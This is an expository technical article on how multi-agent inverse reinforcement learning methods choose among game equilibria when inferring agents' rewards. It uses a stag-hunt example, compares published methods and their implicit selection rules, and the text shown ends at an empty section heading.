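# How multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning chooses among equilibria

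## Rewards, games and equilibria: the background

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers the reward functions of several interacting agents from a record of their behaviour. The agents, or demonstrators, might be drivers merging onto a motorway, bidders in an auction or robots sharing a warehouse floor. A reward function assigns a number to whatever happens to an agent. Researchers know the rules of the setting and usually assume that each demonstrator acts to collect as much reward as it can. Even with one demonstrator, inferring rewards is hard because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. With several demonstrators, one set of reward functions can also support several different stable patterns of joint behaviour, which game theorists call equilibria. Anyone inferring the rewards therefore has to assume something about which equilibrium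 the demonstrators were playing.

### A single demonstrator

The standard model of one decision-maker is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward $R(s,a,s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value from state $s$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

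$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy with the highest value under a given $R$. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a policy, or samples of it, and looks for an $R$ under which that policy is optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized the set of all such rewards and called its large size degeneracy. They used a heuristic to choose from the set, preferring a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

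The laziest member of the set is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, the observed one included, as Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and any other constant would do as well. Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward by

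$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any path, the added terms cancel because the reward the agent gains on entering a state equals, after discounting, the reward it loses on leaving. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on the starting state. The value of every policy from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. For example, a walker who receives the whole reward on reaching home will take the same route as one who receives it in instalments, gaining a little for each step closer and losing a little for each step away.

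How much ambiguity remains depends on how the demonstrator chooses. An agent that takes only the best actions reveals which actions are best, but not by how much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that even a policy that uses every optimal action determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal, a wide class that includes shaping. An agent that chooses noisily, taking better actions more often according to a known formula, reveals more, because the odds of its choices depend on how much better one action is than another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count the degrees of freedom that remain. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to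 one, so the policy provides $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ degrees of freedom, one per state, exactly as many as a potential function has.

Economists who study repeated choices had reached the same result earlier; *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Collecting more data from the same environment does not help.

Someone who only wants to reproduce an expert's behaviour does not need to identify the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm's policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under that unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover it. It also matters little which optimal policy the expert followed. One reward may have many optimal policies, such as going left or right round a lake, but by definition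 they all have the same value from every state.

### Several demonstrators

A Markov game extends the model to $N$ agents. Each agent $i$ has its own actions and its own reward $R_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$, and both the rewards and the next state depend on every agent's action. A game with one state and one step is a normal-form game, which can be written as a payoff table. We write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of all agents except $i$.

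Fu and colleagues remark that optimality is no longer well defined here. How good a policy is for agent $i$ depends on the others' policies, and theirs on agent $i$'s. What survives is a conditional notion. Hold $\pi_{-i}$ fixed, and the other agents become part of the environment: average the rewards and transitions over their actions, and agent $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process. A policy that is optimal in that process is a best response to $\pi_{-i}$. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else, so that for every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

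$$V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}(s) \;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s).$$

In a Nash equilibrium the agents may randomize, but they do so independently. A correlated equilibrium drops that restriction. Imagine a mediator, or a traffic light, that draws a joint action from a distribution $\mu$ and shows each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by departing from the action shown. In a normal-form game this means that for every agent $i$, every action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

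$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[R_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - R_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

Every Nash equilibrium passes this test, with a $\mu$ that factors into independent strategies, and many other distributions pass it too.

Nash and correlated equilibrium are solution concepts, or rules for which joint behaviours count as rational given the rewards. In the inverse problem, a solution concept replaces the optimality assumption of the single-agent case, so each concept defines a different problem. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) treats five of these problems separately. Its conditions on the reward are linear for correlated equilibrium because, once an observer knows $\mu$, the unknown rewards enter the inequality above only as a weighted sum.

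All optimal policies for a given reward are equally good, but two Nash equilibria of the same game can give the same agent quite different values. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the first fundamental difference between the single-agent and multi-agent problems. When the solution concept allows several equilibria, a selection rule has to single one out. The rule may be a convention, a shared history or a line of code.

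### Two hunters

A two-player game is enough to show the difficulty. Rousseau described hunters who can catch a deer only if each keeps to his post, while any of them might run off after a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) gave the story numerical payoffs for two hunters, who each choose Stag or Hare. A hunter who chooses Stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. A hunter who chooses Hare gets $h$ whatever the other does.

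| A hunter's own payoff | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | $h$ | $h$ |

Suppose an observer knows everything in this table except $h$, whose true value is 3. In a one-shot game, potential-based shaping can only add a constant to the payoffs. The known payoffs of 4 and 0 rule out both that and any change of scale, so any remaining uncertainty about $h$ has other causes.

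If the partner plays Stag with probability $q$, a hunter earns $4q$ on average from Stag and $h$ from Hare. Stag is therefore a best response when $q \ge h/4$, which for $h = 3$ means $q \ge 3/4$. Both-Stag and both-Hare are Nash equilibria, because Stag is the best response to a partner who is certain to play Stag (4 against 3) and Hare is the best response to one who is certain to play Hare (3 against 0). At exactly $q = 3/4$, the hunter is indifferent between Stag and Hare, so any mix of the two is a best response. The third and last Nash equilibrium is therefore for both hunters to play Stag with probability 3/4.

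In the mixed equilibrium, the hunters meet at the stag with probability 9/16, and exactly one of them stands there alone with probability 6/16. Each earns 3 on average, the same as if both had hunted hares. The equilibrium is fragile because a hunter who becomes even slightly more than 3/4 confident that the other will choose Stag should switch to Stag outright. The equilibrium probability of Stag is $h/4$, so hunters in this equilibrium go after the stag more often when hares are more valuable. A casual observer who saw them do so would infer that hares were less valuable.

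So the same $h$ supports equilibria worth 4, 3 and 3 to each hunter. If the hunters meet every day, always play the same way and discount the future by $\gamma$, the gap in value between both-Stag and both-Hare grows from 1 to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both-Stag has a lifetime value of 40 for each hunter and both-Hare has 30.

Correlated play adds more possibilities. For example, the hunters could toss a coin at dawn and both hunt stag on heads and hare on tails. A hunter who sees heads knows that the partner will hunt stag and does best to do the same. On tails, the same reasoning favours hare. Each hunter earns 3.5 on average, and no pair of independent strategies reproduces this pattern. With $h = 3$, the general condition reduces to two inequalities for each hunter. Both hunting stag must be at least three times as likely as this hunter hunting stag alone, and this hunter hunting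 hare alone must be at most three times as likely as both hunting hare.

Game theorists have proposed principles for choosing among equilibria, and two well-known ones select different equilibria in this game. An equilibrium $\pi^*$ is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent more than any other equilibrium does, so that $V_i(\pi^*) > V_i(\pi)$ for every agent $i$ and every other equilibrium $\pi$. Both-Stag is payoff-dominant because each agent gets 4, compared with 3 in both-Hare. Risk dominance is a principle for players who have no idea what the other will do. In a symmetric two-by-two coordination game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply to an opponent who plays each action half the time. Against such an opponent, Stag earns $\tfrac12 \cdot 4 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 2$ and Hare earns 3, so both-Hare is risk-dominant. If $h$ were below 2, both-Stag would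 be risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant.

Neither principle reliably predicts what people do. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one. Subjects did not reliably play Stag, as payoff dominance predicts. They played it more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for them to play it. Theoretical predictions also depend on the model. Skyrms reports that in standard models of populations that adapt with occasional random errors, everyone hunts hare almost all the time, but that the outcome can change once hunters learn whom to hunt with. An observer who meets two hunters for the first time therefore cannot deduce from the payoffs alone which equilibrium they will be in, even if the observer knows $h$.

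### Why infer rewards instead of copying behaviour

Knowing players' rewards helps an observer predict what they will do when conditions change. Suppose that an observer has watched the two hunters go after the stag every day. A copy of either hunter's behavior would hunt stag with any partner. An observer who knows that $h = 3$ can predict that the hunter would hunt hare beside a stranger who turns up for the stag six times in ten, since $4 \times 0.6 = 2.4$ is less than 3. If a shared stag were worth 6, the same hunter would join the stranger, for 3.6 against 3. The reward also separates motives that lead to the same behavior. Two people who both hunt hare may prefer hare to their share of a stag, or they may not trust each other. Cao and colleagues connect the need to predict behavior under changed conditions to the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people's decision rules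 shift when policy does, so a model fitted to the old rules fails when a government wants to use it to assess a new policy. Fu and colleagues add a practical use, the design of auctions and other games in which rational play leads to the outcome the designer wants.

These benefits depend on having recovered the right reward, or one close enough to it. Skalse and colleagues proved that when rewards may depend on the next state, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can be practically unconstrained wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old. Cao and colleagues showed that noisy demonstrations of the same reward in two sufficiently different environments determine it up to a constant. In games, the other players are part of the environment, and Fu and colleagues observed that naively learned rewards tend to produce undesirable behaviour with players other than those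 in training. In the hunters' case, daily both-Stag play is also an equilibrium if $h = 1$, so an observer could settle on that value. The observer would then send the hunter after the stag with the unreliable stranger, for an average of 2.4 a day, when the hares were worth 3.

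## Where a method commits to an equilibrium

For given rewards $R$, a solution concept allows a set $E(R)$ of joint policies, such as the three Nash equilibria of the stag hunt. A selection rule, such as payoff dominance or risk dominance, picks one member $\sigma(R)$ of that set or gives each member a probability.

Suppose that the demonstrators' joint policy is $\pi^E$. An observer who assumes only the solution concept has to keep every reward under which that policy is an equilibrium, which is the feasible reward set. An observer who also assumes a selection rule keeps a smaller set, or at most the same one:

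$$\{R : \sigma(R) = \pi^E\} \;\subseteq\; \{R : \pi^E \in E(R)\}.$$

So a rule can only narrow the set of possible rewards. The true reward stays in the set if the rule, applied to it, picks the equilibrium that the demonstrators played, and is excluded otherwise.

In a review of the field, *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bergerson (2021) describes Nash equilibrium as limited in practice because it can leave several outcomes of equal value and no mechanism for choosing among them. The stag hunt shows that the same problem can arise when the values differ.

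Players' actions can sometimes rule out a solution concept, so *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* goes slightly too far in taking the concept as an input on the ground that nobody can infer it from those actions. If one hunter always waited alone at the stag while the other always took a hare, Nash equilibrium would require $h \le 0$ for the first and $h \ge 4$ for the second, which is impossible if hares are worth the same to both. Both-Stag play is less informative. It is a Nash equilibrium for some values of $h$, the best outcome for a team for some values and the risk-dominant equilibrium for some values, so the observer cannot tell from it which of these to assume.

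An assumption about equilibrium selection can enter when a method predicts behaviour from a candidate reward, when it pools demonstrations, or when someone solves the game again under the inferred reward.

### Predicting behaviour from a candidate reward

Many statistical methods score a candidate reward by how probable it makes the data. Under Nash equilibrium alone, that probability is undefined if the reward allows several equilibria. *Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* describes this as an obstacle to Bayesian inference. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) met the same problem in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when they tried to maximize a likelihood, because this requires one explicit distribution over joint behaviour, and the usual solution concepts define that behaviour only implicitly, as whatever satisfies a set of constraints.

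One remedy is to add an explicit rule for choosing among equilibria. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* defines a utilitarian Nash equilibrium as the Nash equilibrium with the highest total value across players. Its algorithm looks for rewards that make the observed policy a Nash equilibrium and bring its total value close to what full cooperation would yield. In two grid worlds where two agents walk to their homes, the algorithm recovered the rewards with zero normalized error, compared with about 0.10 for an older method that assumes a Nash equilibrium but has no rule for choosing one. However, the demonstrators were following a utilitarian Nash equilibrium, so the test shows only how useful the rule can be when it is correct. The paper also claims that this equilibrium is unique in every game, but ties are possible. For example, when two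 identical drivers meet at a junction and one must wait for the other, two Nash equilibria have the same total value.

Other methods compare behaviours directly. In forward solving, the observer proposes a reward, computes an equilibrium of the game under it, compares that equilibrium with the data and adjusts the reward. The solver must return one equilibrium on each pass even when the game has several, so the procedure contains a selection rule even if none is stated. Often the solver's starting point determines which equilibrium it returns.

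Suppose the hunters always play both-Stag and the solver happens to return the risk-dominant equilibrium. When the observer tries the true value, $h = 3$, the solver returns both-Hare, which matches none of the data. The observer then lowers $h$. Once $h$ falls below 2, the solver returns both-Stag and the fit becomes perfect. Fu and colleagues point out that it is hard even to tell whether a solution is correct without enumerating all the equilibria of the candidate reward.

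Conditional inversion avoids the solver. The observer holds the other agents at their observed behaviour and looks for a reward under which each agent's own behaviour is a best response. With a partner who always plays Stag, a hunter gets 4 for Stag and $h$ for Hare, so a hunter who always plays Stag must have $h \le 4$. This bound holds even if both-Hare is also an equilibrium, because the demonstrators have already settled on an equilibrium and the observer only has to check that it is one. Fu and colleagues split an $N$-player game into $N$ single-agent problems in this way, without requiring a unique equilibrium.

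Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, turn the check into an optimization problem. For each player, they take the most that the player could gain by deviating alone from the observed strategies. They add up these gains, call the sum the exploitability, and search for the payoff parameters that make it as small as possible. For both-Stag play, the exploitability is

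$$\varphi(h) = 2\max(0,\; h-4),$$

with an equal contribution from each hunter. It is zero for every $h$ up to 4, so the minimization yields a whole range of values. Goktas and colleagues observe that the set of parameters that rationalize the behaviour can be convex, meaning that it has no gaps, even when the set of Nash equilibria is not. The stag hunt is an example. The admissible values of $h$ form an unbroken interval, whereas the three equilibria for $h = 3$ are isolated points. This is part of why checking a given equilibrium can be so much easier than finding one.

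The same step works for players who make mistakes. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), each agent takes an action with probability proportional to the exponential of $\lambda$ times its expected return, given the other agents' policies. The precision $\lambda$ measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. For a hunter whose partner plays Stag with frequency $q$, the odds of Stag against Hare are $\exp(\lambda(4q - h))$. An observer who knows $\lambda$ and has counted how often each hunter plays Stag can solve for $h$ without working out how many equilibria the noisy game has.

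### Pooling the demonstrations

Conditional inversion still requires the other agents' behaviour, which the observer must estimate from recordings. At this point, most methods assume that all the recordings come from the same equilibrium, which Fu and colleagues describe as a common formulation. Goktas and colleagues assume that the observed histories are samples from a single Nash equilibrium. Yu and colleagues prove that their estimator converges if the demonstrations are independent draws from one joint distribution.

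The assumption is harmless for a single pair of hunters with settled habits. It fails in a village where half the pairs always hunt stag and the other half always hunt hare. An observer who pools the village's records finds that the average hunter plays Stag half the time. An observer who also treats hunters as independent would expect that, on any given day, half of all pairs have one partner hunting stag and the other hunting hare, although no pair ever does this. The observer's model gives every hunter a partner who plays Stag with probability one half, and an $h$ inferred from responses to that partner can be wrong for every hunter in the village.

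Correlated equilibrium fits the village's records better because it allows the pooled distribution. The records look exactly like those of hunters who toss a coin at dawn and both follow it. But the observer would still mispredict particular pairs, expecting a pair that hunted stag yesterday to switch to hare about half the time.

Pooling can also turn a mild belief about selection into near-certainty. Suppose the observer is sure that $h$ lies between 0 and 4 and gives even odds on whether it is below or above 2. The observer also believes that a pair of hunters ends up in the risk-dominant equilibrium nine times in ten and in the other pure equilibrium one time in ten. One day of both-Stag play then makes $h$ nine times as likely to be below 2 as above it. If the hunters settled on their equilibrium once and for all, nine more such days add no evidence. But if the observer treats every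 day as a fresh selection, ten days of both-Stag play give odds of $9^{10}$ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to one, that $h$ is below 2, even though its true value is above 2.

### Solving the game again

Conditional inversion also puts off part of the selection problem until after the inference. Researchers often test an inferred reward by computing how agents would behave under it, and applying the reward to a new setting requires the same computation. Both uses involve choosing an equilibrium if the game has several.

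An observer who knows the exact reward must still choose an equilibrium. Having established that $h = 3$, the observer might run a solver that returns both-Hare. The observer would then predict that each hunter earns 3 a day, when the demonstrators earned 4, and might wrongly blame the inferred reward. The same problem arises if a shared stag becomes worth 5 to each hunter. Both-Stag and both-Hare remain equilibria, with both-Stag still payoff-dominant and both-Hare still risk-dominant, since Stag now earns 2.5 against a half-and-half opponent and Hare earns 3. Hunters who have always hunted stag together will presumably continue to do so, but that prediction depends on their history and does not follow from the payoffs.

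The observer doesn't have to choose an equilibrium when the hunter is beside the unreliable stranger, because it knows the stranger's habits and only has to compute the hunter's best response.

Fu and colleagues ran a full transfer test in a simulated first-price auction with four bidders. They inferred one bidder's utility function, lowered the other bidders' average valuations by 1 and computed an equilibrium of the new auction with the inferred utility in place of the true one. When the bidder's mean valuation was the only unknown in the utility function, the bidder earned 0.458 on average, against 0.464 with the true utility. When they used a neural network for the utility, the bidder earned 0.366, less than the 0.386 it earned by repeating its old bidding strategy. Fu and colleagues suspect that the neural network did badly because the training auction left too much of the utility function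 undetermined.

The auction was an easy test of equilibrium selection, though. Fu and colleagues chose auctions because equilibrium bids reveal bidders' valuations under mild assumptions, and they limited each bidder to bids proportional to its valuation. In a stag hunt, even the true payoffs could fail such a test if the solver returned a different equilibrium from the one the players chose.

A method can apply its selection rule again in the new game. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) work with regret, the amount a player could gain by changing its action according to some fixed plan. They allow only predictions with no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever weights the players put on a known list of payoff features. Infinitely many distributions usually meet that condition, and they choose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most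 spread out. For a new game, they impose a similar condition on regret and maximize entropy again.

Goktas and colleagues keep an equilibrium instead of a rule for choosing one. They look for a simulacrum, their term for payoff parameters and an associated Nash equilibrium that together reproduce the observed histories on average. This settles which equilibrium to use for prediction as long as the game stays the same. That equilibrium may differ from the one the demonstrators played, because several equilibria can generate the same histories. If the payoffs change, the stored strategies may no longer form an equilibrium.

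### The same hunters under three assumptions

The stag hunt shows how much the choice of assumption matters. The observer again knows every payoff except $h$, whose true value is 3, and has seen one pair of hunters play the same way every day.

| Assumption about the hunters | Both-Stag observed | Both-Hare observed |
|---|---|---|
| They play some Nash equilibrium | $h \le 4$ | $h \ge 0$ |
| They maximize their total payoff as a team | $h \le 4$ | $h \ge 4$ (false) |
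| They play the risk-dominant equilibrium | $h \le 2$ (false) | $h \ge 2$ |

Conditional inversion gives the bounds in the first row, because Stag is a best response to Stag if $4 \ge h$ and Hare is a best response to Hare if $h \ge 0$. A team compares total payoffs, which are 8 if both hunt stag and $2h$ if both hunt hare, so it hunts stag if $h \le 4$ and hare if $h \ge 4$. Splitting up earns only $h$, which is never better than both alternatives. The bounds in the last row hold because risk dominance switches from both-Stag to both-Hare at $h = 2$.

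Assuming the correct rule can tighten the bound on $h$. If the hunters play both-Hare because it is risk-dominant, an observer who assumes this learns that $h$ is at least 2, whereas Nash equilibrium alone gives only $h \ge 0$. The team assumption excludes the true value of $h$ in this case. When the hunters play both-Stag, the team assumption gives the same bound as Nash equilibrium, but risk dominance excludes the true value. The hares are worth 3 in both cases, so the observer cannot tell from the payoffs which rule is safe to assume.

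The contradiction is clearest when an observer sees one pair of each kind and knows that hares are worth the same to everyone. The team assumption then requires $h \le 4$ and $h \ge 4$, so the observer concludes that $h$ is exactly 4. Risk dominance requires $h \le 2$ and $h \ge 2$, so an observer who assumes it concludes from the same data that $h$ is exactly 2. Both conclusions are wrong. An observer who assumes only Nash equilibrium can conclude only that $h$ is between 0 and 4, a range that includes the true value.

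More data of the same kind would not correct either mistake. Another thousand days of both-Stag play would make the observer more certain that the hunters play both-Stag, but it would not change the bound $h \le 2$, which comes from the rule. Outside evidence could help. For instance, if the observer knew from market prices that a hare is worth less than 4, a pair that always hunted hare would refute the team assumption.

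### Which methods state their rule

Some methods try to avoid needing a selection rule by using a solution concept that allows only one equilibrium. Yu and colleagues assume that agents take turns responding noisily to one another's actual actions. They call the long-run distribution of the resulting joint actions a logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium (LSBRE), which is unique for given rewards and precision. Freihaut and Ramponi add an entropy term that rewards agents for randomizing, and claim that this makes the equilibrium unique. The result is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which every agent responds noisily to the others' noisy policies.

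The assumption is easier to miss in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, where Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) train policies until a classifier cannot tell the policies' behavior from the demonstrators'. They cite multiple equilibria as a reason most earlier imitation methods do not carry over to several agents, but according to Fu and colleagues, their method requires the game to have a unique equilibrium.

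| Method family | Solution concept | Selection rule | Stated or implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional inversion (Fu and colleagues) | Nash equilibrium | None for fitting; a later solver brings its own | Implicit |
| Noisy conditional inversion (*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*) | QRE | None for fitting; a later solver brings its own | Implicit |
| Forward solving | Often Nash equilibrium | Whichever equilibrium the solver returns | Usually implicit |
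| Team play | Joint policy with the highest total value | None beyond the concept; ties remain | Stated |
| Utilitarian equilibrium (*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games*) | Nash or correlated equilibrium | Highest total value; ties remain | Stated |
| Maximum entropy (Waugh and colleagues) | Approximate correlated equilibrium | Greatest entropy | Stated |
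| Entropy-regularized play (Freihaut and Ramponi) | QRE | None, if the equilibrium is unique as claimed | Stated |
| Stochastic best response (Yu and colleagues) | LSBRE | None; unique by construction | Stated |
| Adversarial imitation (Song and colleagues) | Nash equilibrium | Relies on a unique equilibrium | Implicit |

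## The rewards that one observed Nash equilibrium allows

The observer needed to know every other payoff to infer $h \le 4$ from daily both-Stag play. An observer who knows none of the payoffs faces a much larger feasible reward set. Freihaut and Ramponi define this set for an observed Nash equilibrium $\pi^E$, pure or mixed, of any Markov game. It contains every collection of rewards $R = (R_1,\dots,R_N)$ under which $\pi^E$ satisfies the Nash inequality for every agent, state and alternative policy.

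The preprint that Freihaut and Ramponi posted in February 2025 makes this inequality strict. Read literally, the strict inequality leaves the set empty, because the alternatives include the observed policy itself, and a policy cannot do strictly better than itself. The version published at NeurIPS later that year allows equality. This admits mixed equilibria, in which agents are indifferent between actions, but also rewards that are the same everywhere. The main text of the preprint contains neither the result on the Nash gap nor the experiment on new equilibria described below.

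### The explicit form for a pure equilibrium

If every demonstrator takes one definite action in each state, the feasible rewards have a simple form. For each agent $i$, state $s$ and joint action $a$,

$$R_i(s,a) = V_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V_i(s') - A_i(s,a).$$

Here $V_i$ can be any function of the state, and it turns out to be agent $i$'s value in the observed equilibrium. The advantage term $A_i(s,a)$ is what agent $i$ loses if the agents take the joint action $a$ once and then return to the equilibrium. Its permitted values depend on who has departed from the observed actions:

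- if nobody has, $A_i(s,a) = 0$;
- if only agent $i$ has, $A_i(s,a) \ge 0$;
- if any other agent has, $A_i(s,a)$ can be any number, positive or negative.

The two value terms are potential-based shaping of a zero reward, with $-V_i$ as the potential, so they don't affect any agent's incentives. The demonstrations provide information about incentives only through the second condition, which requires that agent $i$ not gain by deviating alone.

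The third condition corrects a slip in Freihaut and Ramponi's printed formula. There, the advantage term vanishes whenever another agent deviates from the equilibrium, so the value terms alone fix the reward. In a one-shot game, a hunter who hunts the stag alone would then have to earn 4, the same as a hunter whose partner joins in. This would rule out the true payoff of 0, even though both-Stag is an equilibrium of the true game. Their definition and their stag hunt example both leave such payoffs unrestricted.

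### Why most payoffs stay free

A Nash equilibrium only has to survive deviations by one agent at a time. Let $R_1(x,y)$ be the first hunter's payoff for playing $x$ when the partner plays $y$. Both-Stag play requires

$$R_1(\text{Stag},\text{Stag}) \ge R_1(\text{Hare},\text{Stag}),$$

and that is all it requires of this hunter's payoffs. The partner never hunted hare, so $R_1(\text{Stag},\text{Hare})$ and $R_1(\text{Hare},\text{Hare})$ appear in no constraint. The free share grows quickly with the number of agents. With ten agents and two actions each, an agent has 1,024 payoffs in every state, and a pure equilibrium constrains two of them.

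A mixed equilibrium constrains more payoffs, but only through averages. If the partner plays Stag three times in four and the hunter also mixes, Stag and Hare must earn the hunter the same on average. This gives one equation for the hunter's four unknown payoffs.

Freihaut and Ramponi give two sets of payoffs that are feasible when both hunters are observed playing Stag. The table compares them with the true payoffs for $h = 3$, listing the first hunter's action and payoff first.

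| Joint play | True payoffs | First feasible alternative | Second feasible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, Hare | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, Stag | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, Hare | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Pure Nash equilibria | Both-Stag, both-Hare | Both-Stag | Both-Stag and the two split outcomes |

Under the first alternative, Stag is the better action whatever the partner does, so both-Hare is no longer an equilibrium. Under the second, it is an equilibrium for one hunter to hunt stag while the other hunts hare, which is never the case in the true game. Either mistake may be harmless while the hunters carry on as before, but it can cause problems when someone solves the inferred game and acts on the solution.

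### How costly a feasible reward can be

To measure the damage, Freihaut and Ramponi use the Nash gap. For a learned joint policy $\hat\pi$ and true rewards $R$, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat\pi, R) = \max_i \Big[\max_{\pi_i} V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\hat\pi_{-i})} - V_i^{\hat\pi}\Big].$$

The Nash gap is zero if $\hat\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium of the true game and positive otherwise. With one agent, researchers can compare the learned policy's value with the expert's. In a game, that comparison would penalize a policy for reaching a different equilibrium from the expert's. For example, both-Hare has a Nash gap of zero even though it is worth less to each hunter than both-Stag.

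Freihaut and Ramponi show that a learner who picks a non-constant feasible reward and then computes some Nash equilibrium under it can end up with a Nash gap of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, even when the learner knows the transitions and the observed equilibrium exactly. No gap can grow faster than this, because bounded rewards add up to at most a multiple of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The proof uses a game with two players, two actions and four states. In the starting state, if both players choose $a_1$, they earn 3 and 2 and move to a state that pays each of them 1 per step forever. If both choose $a_2$, they earn 2 and 3 and move to another state that also pays each of them 1 per step forever. If they choose different actions, they earn nothing then or later. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and the demonstrators both choose $a_1$.

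Suppose the learner infers the following rewards for the starting state. It also infers a continuing reward per step of 1 after both agents play $a_1$, 1 after they play different actions, and −1 after both play $a_2$.

| Joint action in the starting state | True rewards | Inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1, a_1$ | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| $a_1, a_2$ | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| $a_2, a_1$ | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| $a_2, a_2$ | 2, 3 | −2, −2 |

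The inferred rewards are feasible because a player who leaves $a_1$ while the other stays there still earns 2 immediately and 1 per step afterwards, and so gains nothing. But under these rewards the two mismatches are also equilibria, and both-$a_2$ no longer is. In the true game, either player in a mismatch could switch actions and earn at least 2 immediately and then 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Nash gap is 11 for one mismatch and 12 for the other. If a solver picks one of the three inferred equilibria at random, the expected gap is at least $2/(3(1-\gamma))$.

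The proof shows only that such a gap can occur, whereas the proposition is worded to cover any algorithm that picks a feasible, non-constant reward. The true reward is also feasible and would produce no gap. The example also relies on exact ties in the inferred reward. If a player lost even slightly by deviating alone from $a_1$, neither mismatch would be an equilibrium.

The same failure can occur without ties when there are more actions. Suppose the hunters have a third option, Sleep, whose true reward is always 0, and they play both-Stag every day. A learner might correctly infer that against a partner who hunts stag, Stag earns 4, Hare 3 and Sleep 0. But it has never observed a hunter whose partner sleeps, so it can assume that Sleep then earns 5 and everything else 0. Under these inferred rewards, both-Sleep is a strict equilibrium. Under the true rewards, either hunter could switch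 to Hare and earn 3 a day, so the Nash gap is $3/(1-\gamma)$, or 30 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

Freihaut and Ramponi also tested their matching game numerically, over 10,000 repetitions. In each one, they computed an equilibrium, had an algorithm pick a reward that made it feasible, and compared the equilibria under that reward with the true ones. They then drew an equilibrium at random from the resulting list and measured its Nash gap under the true reward. New equilibria appeared, and some were exploitable. The paper shows the averages only in a bar chart and describes the algorithm only as one that returns a feasible reward. How often new equilibria appear depends on how an algorithm chooses from the feasible set, so the experiment gives little indication of how common the problem would be with another method.

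More data would not remove this ambiguity, but they help with the separate problem of estimating the feasible set. For a pure equilibrium, Freihaut and Ramponi prove that a learner who can query a simulator at any state and joint action needs a number of samples of order

$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\,|S|\,\prod_i |A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, to estimate the set to accuracy $\varepsilon$. Here $R_{\max}$ bounds the rewards, $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A_i|$ the number of agent $i$'s actions. The product over agents makes the bound grow exponentially with their number.

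A sensibly chosen reward from the set can still be useful. In a small grid world with two agents, Freihaut and Ramponi started from a random reward and looked for a nearby feasible one under which agents would lose as much as possible by deviating. They then changed the environment. A direct copy of the demonstrators' behaviour still did reasonably well when certain upward moves succeeded only half the time. When an obstacle blocked the way altogether, one agent never reached its goal with the copied behaviour, but agents using the inferred reward found a new route. They present this as a simple case in which inference from one equilibrium works, and do not claim that it works in general.

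### Requiring every true equilibrium to survive

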